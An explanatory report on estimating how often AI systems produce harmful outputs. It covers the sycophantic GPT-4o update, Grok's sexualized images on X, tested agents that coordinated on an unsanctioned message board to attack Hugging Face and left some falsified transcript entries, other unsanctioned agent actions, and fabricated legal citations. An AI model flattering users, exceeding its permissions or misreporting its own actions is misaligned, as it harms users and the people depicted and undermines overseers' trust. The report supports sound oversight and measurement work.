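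### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Negative feedback reveals only the faults that users dislike. For example, the April 2025 GPT-4o update made ChatGPT more flattering, which many people enjoy.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's replies with several reward signals and makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including some to memory, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

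OpenAI's A/B tests compare versions of a model in live use, based on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These measures mainly reflect whether people like the replies. The update did well in its A/B test, but OpenAI had trained it partly to earn favorable ratings, so those ratings were weak evidence that the replies had improved.

Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Nobody had explicitly asked them to check for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation that tracked sycophancy. It weighed the testers' unease against the favorable numbers and decided to launch, which it later said was the wrong call.

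The exposure window had several stages:

- On Thursday, April 24, OpenAI began the rollout, and it finished on Friday.
- Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects.
- On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

Anyone counting sycophantic replies would need separate rates for the periods before and after Sunday night, because the new prompt changed the behavior while the faulty model was still live.

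OpenAI had expected the change to be fairly subtle and hadn't announced it in advance, so users had to notice it for themselves. Users complained publicly that the model had become too flattering, and by April 30 several journalists had contacted Willison (2025) about what he called "a big story". OpenAI says it spent the weekend monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and that the problem was clear by Sunday. In its first account, OpenAI thanks everyone who spoke up, so the complaints evidently mattered. But neither of its accounts gives that weekend's thumbs ratings, which may have stayed high throughout.

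OpenAI then committed to blocking launches over issues such as hallucination, deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good, and to giving testers' judgment more weight. It also promised sycophancy evaluations, an optional "alpha" phase for volunteers, and release notes that explain known limitations. In its first account, it had said it would revise how it uses feedback, weighting long-term satisfaction heavily, and give users more control over ChatGPT's personality.

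Asking people later could catch advice they came to regret. It would work less well for false beliefs, since people who still hold them may remain satisfied. Conversations in which Claude users had apparently adopted false beliefs also received more thumbs-up than the baseline.

A rare fault can leave average ratings almost unchanged even if everyone affected hates it. Suppose users rate 1% of the 26 million exposed conversations in the invented incident, and 10% of ratings are normally negative. The 32,500 occurrences would receive about 325 ratings. Even if all 325 were thumbs-down, the negative share would rise only from 10% to about 10.1%. To notice the problem, someone would have to read the rated conversations or sort them by topic.

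### What drug-safety reporting can and can't measure

Drug regulators have long relied on voluntary reports from doctors and patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has processed about 6 million reports a year on drugs, vaccines and other products. In March 2026 it began moving them into one public system, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. The reports can reveal what the agency calls signals, such as clusters of events that might point to an unknown risk.

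The FDA also warns that the reports can't be used to estimate how often an event occurs. Many are duplicates, the information in them is unverified, and a report doesn't establish that the product caused the event. The system's disclaimer, as relayed by the law firm Reed Smith, adds that people may under-report events and that the system has no information on how often people use each product. According to the Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, the disclaimer also says that the data alone can't show changes in rates over time or differences between products.

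A simple way to look for a signal is to compare the share of reports that concern the behavior across model versions. In the invented incident, suppose 150 of 5,000 complaints about the faulty update (3%) concern advice to stop a medicine, compared with 30 of 10,000 about the previous version (0.3%). The tenfold difference is a good reason to investigate, but it overstates how much worse the update was. In the replay, the faulty version gave the advice only four times as often, and the newspaper story could account for the rest of the difference.

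*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviews 37 studies from 12 countries that compared voluntary reports with reactions found by intensive data collection. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. This range is too wide for a standard correction, because one report represents between five and six reactions at 82% and 50 reactions at 98%.

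Severity doesn't guarantee a report either. Across 19 studies of specific serious reactions, a median of 85% still went unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, were reported to the national monitoring program. At one Australian center, by contrast, reports were filed for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. An investigator therefore can't assume that people will report a chatbot's worst replies.

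*Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon et al., 2023) reviewed 13 studies of why patients don't report harmful reactions to drugs. Ten found that ignorance was a reason, which included not recognizing a reaction and not knowing that patients could report one. Six cited complacency, often a belief that only safe drugs reach the market, and six found that people put off reporting or thought it was too much work. In all three studies that found an effect of education, better-educated people reported more. Similar obstacles probably affect chatbot users, who may not know that a fluent answer about their heart medication is wrong.

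Publicity can change reporting dramatically while the product stays the same. In 2017 New Zealand moved 45,000 patients to a different generic version of venlafaxine, an antidepressant. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the reports of adverse reactions before and after the news covered patients' complaints:

| Period | Average reports per month |
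|---|---|
| Before any coverage | 6 |
| During newspaper coverage | 25.5 |
| During television coverage | 79 |

Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television stories mentioned, rose from an average of 0.4 a month to 24. Dizziness, which they didn't mention, rose from 0.2 to 7. MacKrill and colleagues attribute the surge to the nocebo effect, in which expecting a side effect leads people to experience one or to blame the drug for an ordinary symptom. The coverage may also have prompted people who already had symptoms to report them. These explanations can't be told apart from the number of reports alone.

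A worried user may reread harmless advice as dangerous, but the developer can check the chatbot's stored reply, which the nocebo effect can't alter. The developer also knows how many conversations the faulty version handled, so it has the denominator that the FDA lacks. It still needs to know what share of occurrences people report.

### Incident databases as evidence of frequency

Public databases of AI incidents mostly collect press accounts. Official reports are a limited alternative. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's reporting rules don't require authorities to publish what they receive, and that the rules in California and New York cover only a few developers and the most serious events.

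The AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. An entry is good evidence that something happened and often describes how it led to harm. But *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that the press favors surprising or controversial cases, and that only a very small fraction of reported incidents reach the database, almost all from English-language media. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that incident databases overrepresent cases involving large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone reports.

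Trends in the counts are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing biases: public attention to AI leads to more incidents being reported, but individual failures become less newsworthy as the technology becomes routine. Late entries can also make recent months look safer than they were. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found an average reporting delay of 170 days for 75 incidents involving self-driving cars.

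Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users. A language model found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of the 12, six described individual cases, three described safety tests, and three were broad accounts, such as OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Their estimate of the number of harmful conversations rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, almost entirely because of two of the broad accounts.

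They then estimated the totals from the number of chatbot users and OpenAI's published figures:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching database entries | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

The number of entries rose sixfold while the estimated harmful share fell by almost half. Mengesha and colleagues treat the decline as uncertain and give 59% weight to the classification that harm per conversation fell as use grew. The totals are probably too high, because the assumed failure rates come from OpenAI's deliberately difficult test conversations. Even so, the example shows that the number of entries can rise while the rate falls.

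Readers can easily mistake a database's claims for measurements. Abraham and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database published an informal blog post calling deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

### Combining reports with a classifier

Capture-recapture is a method that biologists use to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If 80% of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about 80% of the population. An investigator can treat the classifier's confirmed flags as the first catch and user reports as the second:

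total occurrences ≈ confirmed flags × valid reports ÷ valid reports that the classifier also flagged

Based on reviewers' labels, about 26,000 of the classifier's 104,000 flags in the invented incident are true occurrences. The company has 150 valid user reports, and the classifier flagged 120 of the reported conversations. The estimated total is 26,000 × 150 ÷ 120, or 32,500 occurrences. The report rate is therefore 150 ÷ 32,500, or about 0.46%, so each report represents about 217 occurrences.

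A report is valid if it matches a logged conversation that took place in the exposure window and meets the written criteria. Two complaints about the same conversation count as one report. Failing to match reports to their logs inflates the estimate. If the company wrongly treated 20 of the 120 flagged reports as unflagged because it couldn't find their logs, the estimate would rise to 39,000.

With 150 reports and an uncertain number of true flags, the 95% interval from capture-recapture is about 28,000 to 37,000. The stratified sample gave a wider range, 25,000 to 55,000, because it contained only one occurrence that the classifier had missed. But capture-recapture is more precise only if the classifier is equally likely to catch reported and unreported occurrences.

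That assumption usually fails because users and classifiers tend to miss the same cases. Both can easily recognize "Stop your blood thinner today," but may miss a friendly paragraph that gradually leads to the same conclusion. The reported cases therefore make the classifier look more sensitive than it is, and the estimate of how often the behavior occurred comes out too low.

Suppose the true total were 40,000, split evenly between blatant and subtle cases:

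| | Blatant | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True occurrences | 20,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Confirmed flags | 18,000 | 8,000 | 26,000 |
| Valid reports | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Reports also flagged | 108 | 12 | 120 |

The totals in the last three rows are the same as before, so the formula still gives 32,500, which is 19% too low. Applying it to each column separately gives 20,000 for each, which adds up to the true total of 40,000. In practice, the subtle group's estimate would be very rough because it depends on 12 matches. Chance variation in those matches alone could put it anywhere from about 14,000 to 33,000.

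The investigator can make this problem worse by using the first user reports to write the classifier's instructions, because the classifier will then be unusually good at finding those cases. The calculation should exclude any reports used to write the instructions.

The estimate can also be too high. This happens if users dismiss blatant cases as nonsense and mostly report subtle ones, which makes the overlap too small. The best check is again to have people label more unflagged conversations. The 0.46% applies only to this incident, so using it to scale up the reports from another one would repeat the mistake described in the drug studies.

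### Checking a screenshot

Anyone can fake a screenshot by editing the image or changing the page's text in a browser. A user can also tell the assistant to answer the next question with "Yes, stop taking your warfarin", ask whether to stop taking warfarin, and crop the instruction out of the screenshot. Custom instructions, which the assistant receives in every chat, can prompt the same answer without appearing in the conversation.

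With the user's permission, a developer can check the post against its records:

1. Ask for the account, the approximate time and a link to the conversation.
2. Find the logged reply and compare it word for word with the image.
3. Read the conversation from the beginning, along with any custom instructions and saved memories. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.
4. Check which version of the model wrote the reply.
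5. Count how many times the user asked for a new answer before getting this one.
6. Apply the same written criteria as in the main count.

Step 5 matters because people can generate replies until they get a bad one. In the invented incident, suppose a question has a 6% chance of producing the bad advice on the faulty version and a 1.5% chance on the previous one. Someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 71% chance of getting the bad advice at least once from the faulty version and a 26% chance from the previous one. An authentic screenshot therefore doesn't show that the behavior is common or that the update caused it.

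A staged question can still expose a real fault. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT supplied them, and it might have done the same for someone who really had the disorder.

A screenshot may be real even if the developer can't find the conversation. The user may have deleted the chat, the log may have expired, or the reply may have come from another company's app under a zero-retention contract. In these cases the developer should call the screenshot unverified rather than fake, particularly since the developer has an obvious interest in discrediting it.

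## Counting harmful outputs from outside the company

People outside the company don't have its logs, so they can count only the outputs that appear in public. In the invented medication incident, where the chats are private, they would have little beyond screenshots and shared links. Grok, however, also answers users publicly from an account on X. Its antisemitic posts appeared there in July 2025, as did millions of sexualized images the following winter.

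On December 29, 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photos. Many users asked Grok to put women, and sometimes children, in bikinis or sexual poses, and it posted the results as replies. X restricted the feature to paying users around January 8 and tightened the restrictions a week later. Several groups' estimates of how many such images Grok posted range from 1.8 million to 3 million.

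### From a public feed to a total

An external count takes six steps:

1. *Define the feed.* The investigator chooses the account, the start and end times, and the unit. Posts and images are different units, because one post can contain several images.
2. *Get the total.* This is the number of outputs the account posted in that time. It usually comes from the platform's data interface or from an analytics company that uses it.
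3. *Draw a random sample.* Searching for "bikini" would find many examples but couldn't give a rate.
4. *Classify the sample* against written criteria.
5. *Check by hand.* People should look at some of the items the classifier passed as well as those it flagged.
6. *Extrapolate:*

   occurrences ≈ outputs in the window × share of the sample that meets the criteria

An error in the total number of posts causes a proportional error in the estimate. If an analytics company missed a tenth of the posts, the estimate would be a tenth too low, and a larger sample wouldn't fix it.

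### Four counts of Grok's images

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports results from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse. The Center drew a random sample of 20,000 images and classed 12,995 (65%) as sexualized, including 101 (0.5%) that probably showed children. It extrapolated these counts to 3,002,712 and 23,338 images, which implies that it sampled from a total of about 4.62 million.

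Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) published a separate estimate in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They got their total of 4.4 million images from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand.

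Bouchaud (2026) used Google's Gemini to label about 20,000 images for *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted the sexualized images from a single day and found a rate of up to 6,700 an hour, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, which cites Bloomberg.

| Count | Images examined | Window | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
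| The Center | 20,000, random | December 29 to January 8 | Photorealistic people in sexual poses, underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids | 65%, about 3.0 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | January 1–7, extrapolated to December 31 to January 8 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Bouchaud | About 20,000, with no content filter | December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53%, with no total |
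| Oh | One day's images | 24 hours | Sexualized images | Up to 6,700 an hour |

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives January 9 as the end of the Center's window. But the Center's rate of 190 sexualized images a minute matches a window of 11 full days, which more likely ended on January 8.

### Why the results differ

The gap between 3.0 million and 1.8 million exists mostly because Conger and colleagues counted only images of women. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that the Center's figure for women was almost two million, or at most 43% of all the images. In Bouchaud's sample, 53% of the images showed minimal attire and 81% of those showed women, which also gives 43%. Both figures are close to the Times's 41%, even though the three teams used different samples and models.

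The disagreement is mainly about sexualized images that did not show women, which made up at least 22% of the Center's sample but only about 10% of Bouchaud's. One reason is probably that the Center's definition includes sexual poses in ordinary clothes. The definition excludes cartoons, but according to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026), the Center separately estimated about 9,900 cartoon-style images of children. Adding these would raise its figure for children by more than 40%.

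Bouchaud's percentage also depends on the denominator. It is 53% of all images, while the report gives 55% for images that show people. The two figures are slightly inconsistent, because people appeared in 94% of images and 55% of 94% is about 52%. The difference is too small to matter here.

The choice of window affects totals more than percentages. Grok posted 311,762 images, about 35,000 a day, in the nine days before Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on December 31. Over the next nine days it averaged about 490,000 a day, and The New York Times' *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* puts the peak at nearly 600,000. Most of Bouchaud's window falls before this surge. The Center's window includes two days before it, which would add only about 70,000 images at the earlier rate. This explains part of the difference between the 4.6 million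 and 4.4 million totals.

The two totals may not be independent. Red Hot Cyber's description of the Center's method doesn't give the source of the 4.6 million figure. Engadget's reporter had heard that many analytics services for X are reliable because they use the platform's own data interface. If both totals came from that interface, they would share any gaps in its data.

The daily volumes also help to date Oh's count. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* places it in late December, but Grok was posting only about 1,400 images of any kind an hour before December 31, so a rate of 6,700 sexualized images an hour is plausible only from that date onward. Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) puts the peak in January. Multiplying 6,700 by the 264 hours in the Center's window gives about 1.8 million. The match with the Times's figure is a coincidence, because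 one day's rate can't represent a period in which the volume rose more than tenfold.

The AI detection company Copyleaks found a much lower rate, roughly one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute in the "observed image stream" on December 31, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. That's about 60 an hour, but the rate can't be scaled up to the whole feed without knowing how much of it Copyleaks observed.

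### Chance and judgment

The Center's overall estimate has little sampling error. The sample contained 12,995 sexualized images, which gives a 95% interval of 3.0 million plus or minus about 30,000. The estimate for children is less certain because it depends on 101 images, each of which represents about 231 on X. A count of 101 is compatible with an expected count between about 82 and 123, so the range from sampling error alone is about 19,000 to 28,400 images.

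Classification errors could matter more than sampling error. The Center used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether images were photorealistic, whether they were sexualized and how old the people looked. Red Hot Cyber reports an F1 score of 95% but doesn't say which of these judgments it covers. If it covers sexualized content, precision could be about 90% and sensitivity 100%, or the reverse. The corrected total is the estimate multiplied by precision and divided by sensitivity, so it could be anywhere from 2.7 million to 3.3 million, a margin about ten times the sampling error.

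Red Hot Cyber says that people checked every image the model had identified as showing a child. This removes false positives but doesn't recover images of children whom the model misclassified as adults. If the model found only 80% of the images of children, the sample contained about 126 of them and the estimated total would be about 29,000. Judging age from a picture is also hard, especially for older teenagers. If a second team accepted only 81 of the 101 images, the estimated total would fall to about 18,700. Either change would move the estimate outside its margin of sampling error.

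A spokesperson for the Center told South West Londoner that the estimates came from a "manually reviewed, representative sample", which could be read to mean that people looked at all 20,000 images. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) describes both AI-assisted classification and manual review, which fits Red Hot Cyber's account better.

Bouchaud's figures for children depend heavily on the criteria. Gemini classified 2% of the images, or about 400, as showing someone who looked 18 or younger, regardless of clothing. Bouchaud reviewed these by hand and identified 30 images of girls and young women in minimal attire. That is 0.15% of the sample, less than a third of the Center's 0.5%. Chance can't explain the gap, but Bouchaud's earlier window and narrower criteria might. Quoting the 2% as the share of sexualized images of children would overstate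 Bouchaud's result by a factor of about 13.

Bouchaud also checked 100 images by hand and reported that they confirmed the main percentages. With only 100 images, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so this check would catch a large error but not a moderate one.

### What the public images don't show

The Center did not analyze the prompts or original photos, so, as The Independent notes, it couldn't tell which images were edits of real photos, whether an original was already sexualized, or whether the person had consented. But *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes all 3 million images as non-consensual.

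Bouchaud has indirect evidence about consent from a separate collection of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those, the person mentioning Grok had not written the original post. This suggests that many of the people pictured had not asked for an edit. But the collection covers every kind of request to Grok, and the author of a post isn't always the person in its photo.

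Details also changed as others repeated the numbers. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) applies the 53% to the 50,000 posts instead of the 20,000 images. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a later brief from Bouchaud's own organization, AI Forensics, says that all 50,000 posts asked Grok for images, whereas Bouchaud originally found that at least a quarter did.

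Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. The Center's figure is a central estimate, not a minimum. It counts sexualized images that probably show children, which is a broader category than illegal material, and the Center's researchers took steps to avoid viewing illegal material. The distinction could matter in court because Virginia cites the estimate in a lawsuit, according to AiSeek's *Virginia suit cites more than 20,000 images of children* (2026).

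None of the counts measures how many people the images depicted or how many saw them. For comparison, Conger and colleagues cite Mr. Deepfakes, a defunct forum that at its peak hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people. The total number of images isn't enough to work out how many people Grok's images depicted, because one woman may appear in hundreds of them.

Outside counts also miss images that users made privately. In January, Grok's app and website still let people generate sexual content out of public view. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) reports that its analysts found criminal images of children aged 11 to 13, apparently made with the Grok Imagine tool. Users of a dark web forum had boasted of making such images. AI Forensics analyzed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming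 majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Its brief doesn't explain how it selected the conversations, so the finding isn't a rate for the app, but it does suggest that the public images were milder than the private ones.

Individual cases can reveal harm that a random sample would miss. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection identified 65 cases in which Grok had made sexualized or exploitative images involving children, according to Digital Trends' *Child abuse material continues to surface on X despite Elon Musk’s promises* (2026). The authorities already knew that some of the children were abuse victims. The Canadian Centre counted the cases it identified and did not estimate the total, so its 65 cases don't conflict with the Center's estimate of 23,000.

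X and xAI did not answer the Times's request for comment. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", which could be true even if the Center's count is accurate, because the Center included people in swimwear and underwear. In November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, as Dupré reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026). SpaceX's safety team said it had blocked sexual prompts, according to AiSeek. Neither statement included a competing count. X also said it acted against 780,000 accounts in one month, but that figure measures enforcement across the whole platform.

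### Getting the data

A count like the Center's has to start early, because posts disappear. By January 15, only 29% of the sexualized images of children in its sample were still accessible on X. The same sample drawn that day would have included about 29 of the 101 images, and scaling up to the same total would have given an estimate of about 6,800 instead of 23,300. Engadget reports that images from removed posts could still be opened through their direct web addresses, but this helps only people who had already saved the addresses.

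Collecting posts can also be expensive or legally risky. X charges for large-scale access to its data, and its terms of service forbid automated collection without permission. Musk sued the Center in 2023, claiming that it broke the law when it collected data showing a rise in hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. A small research group might reasonably decide not to collect posts because it couldn't afford such a lawsuit, even one it would win.

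The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some of this data. Article 40(12) requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to publicly available data for studying systemic risks in the EU. These researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. Article 40(4) also lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request data that isn't public, which could in principle include deleted posts and records of who saw an image.

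In practice, a platform can refuse researchers' requests for data. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* reports that the watchdog AlgorithmWatch asked X for data in June 2025 to study how "nudify" apps spread on the platform. X replied that the application had not shown a link to systemic risks in the EU, the same answer, word for word, that it had given many other applicants. AlgorithmWatch complained in July and got no reply. Apple and Google made data from their app stores relatively easy to get, while Meta attached conditions that made it harder to report violations. At the end of 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

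The Commission can measure more than researchers can. It ordered X to preserve its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, and its investigation was still open in early December. With those records, it could count prompts, views and deleted images directly. But AI Forensics points out that the Act did not cover Grok's own website and apps, where the more explicit images seem to have come from.

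### What test accounts can measure

When outputs are private, an outsider can open an account, send scripted prompts and record the replies. This shows what a model can do. How often it does so in real use also depends on what people ask:

rate in real use = Σ (share of real requests of each type × chance of a bad output for that type)

A scripted test measures the second factor but not the first, and only for the types of request the auditor included. In the invented medication incident, suppose an auditor asks 200 blunt questions about stopping a medicine and gets the bad advice 80 times, or 40%. Applying that rate to the 260,000 exposed conversations about prescription medicines would give 104,000 occurrences, more than three times the true 32,500. A test can also miss the fault entirely if it appears only in long conversations or depends on saved memories, because a new account that asks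 single questions may never trigger it.

Grok illustrates the difference between what a model can do and what it usually does. AI Forensics found that the share of images with people in minimal attire fell from about half to under 10% by January 13–14, but on January 20 users could still get Grok to produce sexualized images of people. An auditor who had only the second finding might have missed the improvement, and one who had only the first might have thought the problem nearly solved.

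The fall in that percentage doesn't measure the safeguards alone either, because the mix of users also changed. Verified users made 22% of the images before the restriction and virtually all of them afterward. Conger and colleagues also found that Grok had begun to largely ignore requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. How large the improvement appears depends on whether those outfits count as "minimal attire."

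Requests to Grok on X are public, so an auditor could randomly sample real ones and resend them, which would come closer to measuring frequency. The auditor would need to use photos of consenting adults instead, because repeating the original requests would create new images of the same victims. In most countries, the auditor also could not lawfully test requests for sexual images of children.

Scripted prompts work better for comparisons because the auditor can hold the wording constant. After the outcry, X said it would block users in every country from editing images to show real people in revealing clothing, but would block newly generated images of this kind only where they were illegal. An auditor could check this by sending identical requests from free and paid accounts in several countries.

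## Following outputs beyond the developer's own product

Many harmful replies reach people through products that the model's developer doesn't run. In the invented medication incident, a patient might get the bad advice from a clinic's app, which sends each question to the faulty model and displays the answer under the clinic's name. The developer can count the app's requests but doesn't know who the patients are. The clinic knows who they are, and perhaps who stopped refilling a prescription, but it may not know which model version answered them.

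| How people reach the model | What the developer sees | What the customer sees | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| API, for a company's internal work | Calls, the customer's account, the model version, and text for a limited time | Its staff and what they did with the replies | Documents the company publishes |
| Another company's app | The app maker's calls, often without separate users | Users, the answers displayed, complaints and refunds | Screenshots and reviews |
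| Cloud reseller | Sometimes only usage totals | The same as for an API, while the reseller holds the call records | The same as for an API or app |
| Agent | The model's replies and its requests to use tools | Files, messages and systems that the agent changed | Published code, posts and victims' statements |

The number of calls to a model is a poor estimate of the number of answers an app gives. One question from a patient may trigger three calls if the app first sorts the question by topic and then retries after a timeout, or none if the app reuses a stored answer.

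### Tracing through customers

To combine what it knows with what its customers know, the developer can work through five steps:

1. *Identify the affected customers.* Billing and routing records show which accounts called the faulty version, including zero-retention customers. Resellers have to forward the notice to their own customers, and app makers to any business that licenses their app.
2. *Send search patterns.* The notice should give the exposure window in UTC, every model name and alias involved, the written criteria, and a search to run, such as drug names near "stop" or "skip". The search only finds candidates, so someone still has to apply the criteria. Including 50 test conversations with known answers lets the developer measure how many occurrences each customer's search misses.
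3. *Collect counts in one format.* Each customer reports how many conversations it searched, how many it had already deleted, how many it flagged and confirmed, and how many users they involved.
4. *Remove duplicates.* Request IDs, which APIs commonly return with each reply, let two companies match records without sharing any text.
5. *Follow published copies.* Investigators search websites, social networks and code repositories for distinctive sentences from the confirmed replies, and record the date and views of each copy.

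Suppose three of the invented developer's customers report 500 occurrences: 300 from a symptom checker, 120 from a clinic's app and 80 from an insurer's help desk. The clinic's app runs on the symptom checker, which already reported 100 of the clinic's 120 occurrences, and the insurer logged 40 replies twice. Removing these duplicates leaves 360 occurrences. One of them is a stored answer about blood thinners that the clinic's app showed to 900 patients. If each of the other 359 was shown once, people saw the bad advice 1,259 times.

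Without request IDs, companies can compare hashes, which are short codes computed from text. Identical texts get identical hashes. But if the clinic's app adds a greeting to each reply, none of its hashes will match the symptom checker's, and the total will include the same replies twice.

The EU's AI Act will require some reporting by customers for high-risk systems. Under Article 26, deployers must monitor the system and, where relevant, pass information to the provider. If they have reason to think using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and stop using it. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

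Article 26 doesn't require a count or a search of old logs. For the clinic, the provider would also be the app's maker. The clinic could therefore comply fully without contacting the model's developer, who would depend on the app's maker to pass the report on.

### Counting what agents did

For agents, an investigator should count runs, actions and systems touched, because a single run can be harmless for hours and then affect several organizations. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the counts below come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Hugging Face's forensics team reconstructed the actions in the attack.

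| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Agents launched | Tens of thousands |
| Agents that used an unsanctioned message board | About 1,200 |
| Agents that took part in the attack | About 700 |
| Messages and files on the board | Over 70,000 |
| Attack actions | About 17,600 |

An incident database would probably record all this as one event. The 700 agents were 58% of those on the message board but only 0.8% to 3.5% of those launched, if "tens of thousands" means 20,000 to 90,000. The largest number, 70,000, is a poor measure of the attack because agents also used the board for other projects. METR estimates that by the afternoon of July 11, when most of the agents then using the board had joined the attack, about 60% of the messages and files related to the attack.

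A small fraction of the activity was missing from METR's data, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some falsified entries, all on a small scale. Anyone counting an agent's actions should therefore compare its transcript with logs from the systems it touched.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The affected runs were 8% of the total, with a 95% interval from about 4.5% to 14%. There was also about one unsanctioned action for every six runs, but that figure makes the behavior seem more widespread than it was, because a single run could account for as many as 10 of the 19 actions. The count of affected runs is therefore better for estimating how often an agent goes wrong, and the count of actions is better for estimating how much cleanup is needed.

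Anthropic's July 2026 review of its own models' behavior found three breached organizations and a software package that ran on 15 systems. These figures measure different kinds of spread and can't be meaningfully added, since the 15 systems could belong to anywhere from one to 15 companies.

Counts of agent incidents can also be months late. In June 2026, an incident involved a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance program mainly for older people, but the government did not receive a report of it until September. A government tally at the end of August would have left it out, and any 30-day logs that nobody had saved would have expired by then. An incident count should therefore give the date of each event, the date someone reported it, and the date of the tally.

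### Invented citations in court filings

When someone republishes a model's output, outsiders can sometimes find it without the developer's help. Court filings are the best-documented example. Lawyers and people representing themselves sometimes ask a chatbot for legal precedents and then cite nonexistent ones from its answer in a brief. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about such filings. It listed 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

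The database covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few where AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. As Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, acknowledges, the full number of fake citations is necessarily larger. A filing has to pass through several stages to appear in the database:

entries ≈ filings with invented material × share noticed × share a court writes about × share Charlotin finds

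If each share were one half, the database would contain an eighth of the true number. Nobody knows the real shares, so the total can't be scaled up.

Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) reports that a lawyer in *Dec v. Mullin* cited two nonexistent cases after copying them from another brief. Nobody could locate that brief, and the opposing lawyers missed the fake citations. At least two documents therefore contained the same fake citations, and the court knew the contents of only one.

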